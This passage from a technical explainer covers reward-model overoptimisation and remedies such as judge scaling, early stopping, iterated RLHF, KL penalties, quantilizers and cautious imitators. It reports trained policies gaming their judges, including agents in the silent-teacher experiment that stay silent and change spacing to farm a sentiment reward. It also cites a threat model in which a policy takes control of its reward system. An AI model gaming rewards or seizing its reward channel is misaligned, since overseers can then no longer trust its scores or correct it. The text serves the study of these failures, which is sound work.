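COMET and BLEURT each gave the highest score to translations selected using that same metric, and a slightly lower score to those selected using the other. The chrF score fell, but chrF also penalises good wording that differs from the reference, so the fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. MetricX scores improved in both cases. Some of that improvement is probably real, since earlier studies found that people prefer translations selected this way to ordinary ones. The rest may reflect biases that MetricX shares with the other learned metrics, which have similar designs and training data.

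In ordinary comparisons, a gain of more than one COMET point means that people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this figure is too high when COMET has chosen the translations. COMET and chrF still agreed on whether a translation had improved in about 63% of cases, so a minority of translations caused the conflict between the average scores.

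Interference was weaker when a metric selected the training data instead of the final translations. The researchers trained small models on 80,000 examples, selected from 10 million either at random or by a metric. Each learned metric again favoured the model trained on the data it had selected. But filtering with CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, improved scores on every metric, including chrF, which rose from 24.36 to 26.57. We would expect this if a metric's errors do more damage the more directly it controls the output.

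At WMT in 2024, a system that used COMET to choose its translations came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. The organisers' automatic ranking used MetricX and CometKiwi, not COMET itself, so scoring with different metrics didn't remove the system's advantage.

In August 2025, the organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that automatic rankings may favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidates. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the human results in November. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by metrics in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. These results alone don't prove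 that tuning to a metric caused the gap between the rankings, but they show how misleading the automatic ranking would have been on its own.

### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Larger judges

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the judge grew, so true quality peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer than that, judges of every size did little better than chance.

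Raychev and colleagues found gains from using judges larger than the policy being trained. For each training run of a 4-billion-parameter policy, they averaged the evaluator's five highest ratings. With direct judges, the average was 1,467 for a judge of the same size as the policy, 1,513 for one with 8 billion parameters and 1,630 for one with 14 billion. The evaluator would therefore prefer stories from a policy trained with the largest of these judges over stories from one trained with the smallest about 72% of the time. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter model, averaging 1,488 compared with 1,437.

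Some of this gain may come from larger judges copying the evaluator more exactly, including its mistakes. A larger judge also isn't always available. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that judges usually start from extensively pretrained language models, so they are hard to scale up at will.

#### Stopping early

Stopping the story run at step 320 instead of step 460 would have left its rating 302 points higher. Across the eight matched settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

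Developers can't use the training judge's rating to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising. A fixed number of steps doesn't work either, because policies of different sizes peak at different steps. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. KL divergence may be a better guide, since Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same divergence from their starting points. They also found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping and didn't improve the quality attainable at a given divergence.

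The measured savings are also somewhat too high. The researchers identified each peak afterwards from the evaluator's noisy ratings of about 47 versions of a policy. This is another case of best-of-n selection, so the top version's rating probably overstates its quality.

#### A separate judge for testing

Developers often train a system with one judge and test it with another. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues tested this on the 2024 competition, using every pair of systems that included the one tuned with COMET. They scored each metric on how closely it matched human raters, both in which system it ranked higher and in how confident it was. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

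| Method of testing | All systems | Best systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, the metric used for tuning | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to another learned metric was no better than keeping COMET. chrF, the metric least like COMET, was far worse because it measures translation quality poorly.

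The last row shows MINTADJUST, Pombal and colleagues' own remedy. It learns how COMET scores normally relate to those of other metrics, using translations that weren't chosen with COMET. It then predicts what the tuned system's COMET score should have been. The correction barely changed agreement over all systems and improved it by 0.007 among the best ones. A version that used only metrics with a human reference reached 0.866 over all systems, but it was the best of many versions the researchers tried on the same data.

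Changing how the system chooses its translations may help more. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares its candidates with one another in a round-robin vote. The vote agreed with human judgements much better than the usual metric-based methods did.

A stronger judge isn't always a safe test either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained against one judge can also mislead stronger ones. Human raters remain the most independent check, and WMT still bases its official ranking on them.

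#### Retraining on fresh outputs

Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the judge and continue. Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough prediction of the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover an equal share of the distance d, and each begins with a judge as accurate on the current outputs as the first judge was at the start, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d) + β × d × log k.

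The last term is the benefit of retraining. Two rounds add 0.69 × β × d, four add 1.39 × β × d, and eight add 2.08 × β × d, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so the ordinary random errors remain.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter judges. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people. After one round, the true score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

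Training each new judge on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest labels or a sample of the same size. Averaging the scores of successive judges was no better than using the latest judge alone, although combining judges helped more when each had 160 million parameters.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Returning to the original policy every time was the most reliable choice, so that only the judge kept its training from earlier rounds. When the researchers kept training the latest policy, it didn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao's formula assumes that each round continues from the last, so it may overestimate how well that approach works.

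Fresh labels were easy to get in these experiments because a model supplied them. For stories or research ideas, people would have to supply them in every round. VARL avoids this by continually retraining a discriminator, but that discriminator rewards resemblance to human work. Developers could instead have another model supply the labels, but Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may then adapt to each other while performance on independent tests stagnates or declines.

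Another option is to reuse the old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the judge on its original data but gives more weight to outputs the current policy is more likely to produce. The judge became more accurate on the current policy's outputs, and training reached a higher final reward than the standard method, which stagnated.

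The weight is the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. In the example with three answers, suppose the labels cover human answers and the current policy splits evenly between the common answer and the rare one. Each label on a common answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, each label on a weak answer gets 0, and each label on a rare answer gets 0.5/0.01, or 50. Training now penalizes the judge heavily for errors on the rare answer. But only about ten in 1,000 labelled answers are rare, so a few mistaken labels could mislead it. If the policy finds a trick that isn't in the labelled data, there are no labels to reweight, and someone has to judge new outputs.

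## Using a model of human behaviour as a constraint

Retraining is meant to keep the judge accurate on whatever the policy produces. Developers can also restrict what the policy produces. They still reward it for high scores, but subtract a penalty for outputs that a predictor of human behaviour gives a low probability. This discourages unusual outputs regardless of their quality. Developers hope that most tricks that fool a judge are things people rarely do.

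In language-model training, the predictor is usually the model as it was before reward training. That model learned largely from human text, so it roughly predicts what people would write. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists a penalty on KL divergence from such a model as the most popular safeguard of this kind in 2026. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that many developers who train with verifiers leave out the penalty for efficiency. The study kept it because its own check was incomplete. An action that matched the demonstration was reliably good, but one that differed could be good or bad.

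### The best policy under the penalty

With the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ human predictor),

where β sets the price of departing from human behaviour. The policy that does this best has a simple form:

policy's probability = human probability × e^(reward/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of human probability × e^(reward/β) over all outputs, which makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1.

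*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Adding a little probability to an output changes the objective, per unit added, by

reward − β × log(policy's probability / human probability) − β.

If this were larger for one output than for another, the policy could improve by moving probability from the second to the first. So it must be the same for every output under the best policy, and rearranging that condition gives the formula.

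The table applies it to the example with three answers, using their true quality as the reward.

| β | Common (quality 5) | Weak (quality 3) | Rare (quality 9) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human shares | 60% | 39% | 1% | 4.26 |
| 4 | 69% | 27% | 3% | 4.58 |
| 2 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 5.01 |
| 1 | 50% | 4% | 46% | 6.73 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.02% | 98% | 8.92 |

The rare answer scores 4 points more than the common one, so the policy multiplies the human odds of the rare answer over the common one by e^(4/β). This factor is 55 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 2. A policy under this penalty can therefore favour an answer that people seldom give, unlike a policy rewarded only for resembling people.

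But the formula uses only an output's human probability and its reward. Suppose the rare answer is harmful and the judge mistakenly scores it 9. The policy will still give it 46% of the time when β is 1 and 9% when β is 2. Raising β reduces the damage from such a mistake, but it also makes the policy give an excellent rare answer less often, by the same amount.

AlphaGo's move 37 shows how strongly a penalty for departing from human behaviour can discourage good but unusual moves. For a move that people play once in 10,000 times to become as likely as one they play half the time, its reward must be higher by β × log 5,000, or 8.5β. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the unusual move raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, β has to be below 0.012. A penalty that weak would also do little to stop the policy from exploiting a faulty judge.

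### Quantilizers

A judge's score can be wrong by any amount, and under the formula, a large enough overestimate makes the policy almost certain to choose the overrated answer. If the judge gave the harmful rare answer 20 instead of 9, the policy would choose it more than 99.99% of the time when β is 1. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a policy that limits the effect of such errors by using only the order of the scores.

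Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, ranks the actions a person might take by expected reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often people take each action. In the example, the top 10% of human answers is all the rare answers (1%) and some of the common ones (9%). A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore gives the rare answer 10% of the time and the common one 90% of the time, for an average quality of 5.4. It would do the same if the judge scored the rare answer 20.

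Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof of the guarantee. The human probabilities in the top fraction add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is for people:

quantilizer's probability ≤ human probability / q.

Multiplying both sides by the harm that each action does, and adding up over all actions, gives

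quantilizer's expected harm ≤ human expected harm / q,

provided that harm is never negative. If the rare answer does 100 units of harm and the others do none, people cause 1 unit on average and the quantilizer causes 10, exactly the limit. With q = 0.01, it would always give the rare answer and cause 100.

This guarantee doesn't require us to define harm. Taylor also proved that no other strategy can do better if all we know about the harm is that people cause a limited amount on average. *Explained simply quantilizers* restates this result in plain words and suggests best-of-n sampling as a simpler substitute. An output can be selected only if the policy draws it at least once, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. With 100 candidates, this limit is 10% for the trick stories in the earlier example, and their actual chance is 9.5%.

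The guarantee weakens when a system makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row, and people take each one 10% of the time. A person would take all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately might take all of them every time. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers behaved poorly in repeated games and when ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected reward.

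Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks whose rewards left out part of the goal. In one, a robot had to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised the reward learned to lean over and fall. Quantilizers did better than reward-maximising agents in all three tasks. A quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation in the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. Of the three tasks, the guarantee holds only for the pinball game. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that copied the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the proof.

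### When the predictor is unsure what people would do

Both methods rely on knowing how likely a person is to produce each output. Developers have only a predictor's estimate of this, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an optimiser can exploit errors in that estimate.

Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Training a predictor reduces the divergence from people to the predictor, but safety depends on the divergence from the policy to people. Suppose people never give a certain harmful answer, and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.1%. The divergence from people to the predictor is only 0.001, so the predictor looks excellent. If a policy always gives the harmful answer, the divergence from the policy to the predictor is 6.9, but the divergence from the policy to people is infinite.

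A better predictor would reduce that 0.1% in familiar situations. In a new situation, though, what people would do is uncertain, so a careful predictor has to assign some probability to actions they would never take, and the optimiser can then make those actions common.

#### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, which no computer could run exactly. Its forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts of every program that might be generating the human behaviour. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler explanations count for more. As data arrive, programs that predicted them well gain weight.

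Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any level of expected reward below the maximum. Then there is a policy with an expected reward above v for which

KL(policy ‖ predictor) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × p(h)) bits.

K of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so K is small for simple things. U is the reward function, p(h) is the probability the predictor assigned to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant. A bit is 0.69 nats. The paper states a slightly looser bound, but its proof establishes this one.

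For every program in the predictor, the proof constructs a twin that behaves like the original until E happens and follows the high-reward policy from then on. The twin needs extra instructions to recognise E and to search for a policy that earns enough reward. Their length, Δ, is at most the sum on the right of the formula. The twin's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.

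Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can raise the original's weight relative to its twin's. Since every program has a twin, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E occurs. All of them then predict the high-reward policy, so the predictor must give any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it. The logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the predictor's is therefore at most Δ bits, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

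If Δ were 30 bits, which is unrealistically short, the total penalty for everything the policy did after E would be at most 20.8 nats, however long it ran. Before E, the policy could copy the predictor and incur no penalty.

The bound doesn't depend on how safely people behave, because the twins' later actions come from the reward function and not from human examples. But the theorem is about reward, and Cohen and colleagues connect it to harm by assuming that near-maximal reward requires something dangerous, such as taking control of the system that assigns it. The proof also shows only that such a policy exists, not that ordinary training would find it.

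#### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of human data doesn't appear in the bound. More data can help only by making unprecedented events more complicated, since the simple ones will already have happened. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in a person's second month of life with the simplest one in the past month of an adult's life.

But simple new events never run out. Reaching a particular time step for the first time is an unprecedented event, and some time steps are easy to describe. After a billion steps, for example, the next power of ten is 10^10, which a program can identify from the number 10. After a billion billion steps, the next is 10^19, which a program can identify from the number 19. In binary, 19 has just one more digit than 10, so a billion times as much experience adds about one bit to this part of the bound. The paper proves that the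 complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Using a different measure of departure from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. A 10% limit on this distance would let a policy give a harmful answer 10% of the time, even if people never give that answer and the model of people is perfect. A limit on KL divergence from a perfect model would rule that answer out.

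#### Mixtral and the silent teacher

In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without assistant training, wrote the student's lines. A small sentiment classifier scored each of the student's lines from 0 to 1 for how positive the student sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. Conversations lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral also predicted what a teacher would say.

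The researchers first tried the usual fixed per-token penalty on KL divergence. A low penalty didn't restrain the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a high one prevented it from learning anything. They instead gave the agent a budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence for the whole conversation, which it could use at any point.

The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silent turns were so short that many fitted into a conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent could start with a few silences that were unlikely under Mixtral. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the remaining nats. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or reliably force the student into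 silence, but it still used nearly all 10 nats trying.

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the original model's teaching over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of transcript comparisons, and over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents for 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, the agents were silent about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. The average penalty per token had halved, so a low per-token average doesn't mean that behaviour has stayed close to the original. They recommend looking at the total.

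A budget of 10 nats can make an event certain if the predictor gives it a probability of 1 in 22,026. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's prediction of it. They didn't measure this, and text collected from the web might contain more broken or empty transcripts than expected.

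The experiment supports the idea that a policy can take a penalty once to enter a simple pattern and then stay in it with little further penalty. It doesn't test the rest of the theorem, because nothing unprecedented happened in the conversations and Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor. The proof also relies on the simplicity of the instruction to maximise reward, whereas silence is a simple behaviour regardless of that instruction. The results come from six agents in one artificial task, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had earned much less reward, and no human readers compared the transcripts. Rewarding a teacher for cheerful students was a poor goal, so the experiment shows that the constraint failed to make up for a bad reward, but not that it would fail with a better one.

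### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with one that gives an action a low probability whenever it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

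Suppose two models are plausible, and there is now a harmful fourth answer.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Weak | 39% | 45% | 39% |
| Rare and excellent | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the person | – | – | 11% |

An average of the two models would give the harmful answer a probability of 2.5%, which an optimiser could exploit. The imitator gives it zero because one plausible model rules it out, and gives the excellent answer zero for the same reason.

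If the true model of the person is in the plausible set, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the person's. The KL divergence divides by the imitator's probability, so the penalty is at least as strong as one based on the real person. Cohen and colleagues describe the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

A setting called α determines how many models count as plausible. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, the probability that it always counts as plausible is at least 1 − α/w. For example, if w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, this probability is at least 99%.

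The imitator also asks less and less often. If θ is the probability that it asks at a given step, and there are N possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

N × (24/w + 12) / α³.

In a simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It considered 531,441 models of the agent it was imitating. Across 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. About 12,300 of those steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit would be about 2 × 10^50. The proof guarantees that requests eventually become rare, but a limit this large doesn't give a useful estimate of how many there will be.

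Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator for a language model. The exact version would have to track every possible program. A handful of trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but they might all leave out the same possibility, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on them where a catastrophe is possible. The guarantee also requires the true model of the person to be among those considered, which is unrealistic for real people, and choosing α requires an estimate of that model's starting weight. A person also has to be available to answer the imitator's queries. Even if the constraint worked, the researchers expect it would limit how far a system could surpass people.

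Later work examines when asking for help can prevent disasters. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an algorithm must either ask a mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn by standard methods, their algorithm eventually asks rarely and performs nearly as well as the mentor. The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes a learner that acts by itself in situations close to ones it has already asked about and asks in all others, so it needs a reliable measure of when two situations are close.

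A method with a similar form already runs on existing models. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) use several models, of which at least s should be safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm draws an output from a random model and accepts it with a probability equal to

average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all the probabilities

that the models give to that output. If it rejects every draw in R attempts, it gives no answer. Its risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

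With three models and s = 2, the algorithm never accepts an output that only one model would produce. If one model gives an excellent answer a probability of 10% and the others each give it 1%, the algorithm accepts it a quarter of the time. Kalai and colleagues tolerate these rejections because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. They tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation. For text, even harmless language models may agree too little on exact outputs for the method to answer often.

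### Predictors that are too sure of themselves

Cohen's theorem concerns a predictor that is properly uncertain in new situations, but real neural networks can be overconfident in them. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict experts' movements in simulated robot tasks in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Each network predicted an average movement and a spread around it. The spread should have grown in situations unlike the demonstrations, but it shrank almost to zero.

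If the policy and the predictor have different average movements, the KL divergence includes the term

(difference between the averages)² / (2 × predicted spread²).

For a difference of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, this term is 0.5 nats. If the spread falls to 0.05, the term rises to 50 nats. It then heavily penalises the policy for departing from the prediction in the situations where the prediction is worst. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable and led to worse policies.

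Setting a minimum spread stops the penalty from becoming extremely large, but it still pulls the policy towards bad predictions. The researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. Policies trained with it did much better than those from the leading methods on walking and hand-control tasks.

This solution makes the predictor more like the one in Cohen's theorem. A wide spread lets the policy try good movements that the experts never showed, but it also lowers the penalty for bad ones. That trade-off is sensible for robots learning in a simulator, where a failed attempt does little harm. It would be riskier for a system that can do permanent damage.

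### Replies and newer tests

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the penalty works on too small a scale, keeping individual sentences natural but doing little to restrain long-term plans. A model could write several natural paragraphs that lead to cheating. The silent teacher is consistent with this, since each further silence was easy to predict from the ones before it.

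On the same forum, a commenter responding to Cohen and colleagues' work under *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes looking at summaries of behaviour, since strange behaviour with a low KL divergence might still look strange in summary. For example, "the teacher never answers" would be an odd description of a lesson even if each empty line was predictable. The commenter notes that someone would have to test whether a model also gives such summaries a low probability.

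Other researchers have studied how strong the penalty should be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four patterns as a policy moves from its starting point towards higher scores. True quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In the second case, quality peaks at a certain strength of optimisation, which the paper calls the hacking threshold. As with deciding when to stop training, a developer needs some independent evidence of quality to set β.

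*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers which outputs to collect that evidence from. Experts can label outputs to correct a judge that overrates a few rare ones. But in experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, labelling the current policy's outputs didn't stop the policy from exploiting the judge. Those labels may reveal the error that the policy exploits now but leave the judge with another one.

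The paper's alternative is to draw samples that cover the whole range of policies that could result from correcting the judge and optimising again. Labelling these samples reduced the exploitation in both tasks. Neither task tests the central case of Cohen's theorem, in which a policy behaves normally until something unprecedented happens. Samples collected beforehand might not contain that event.
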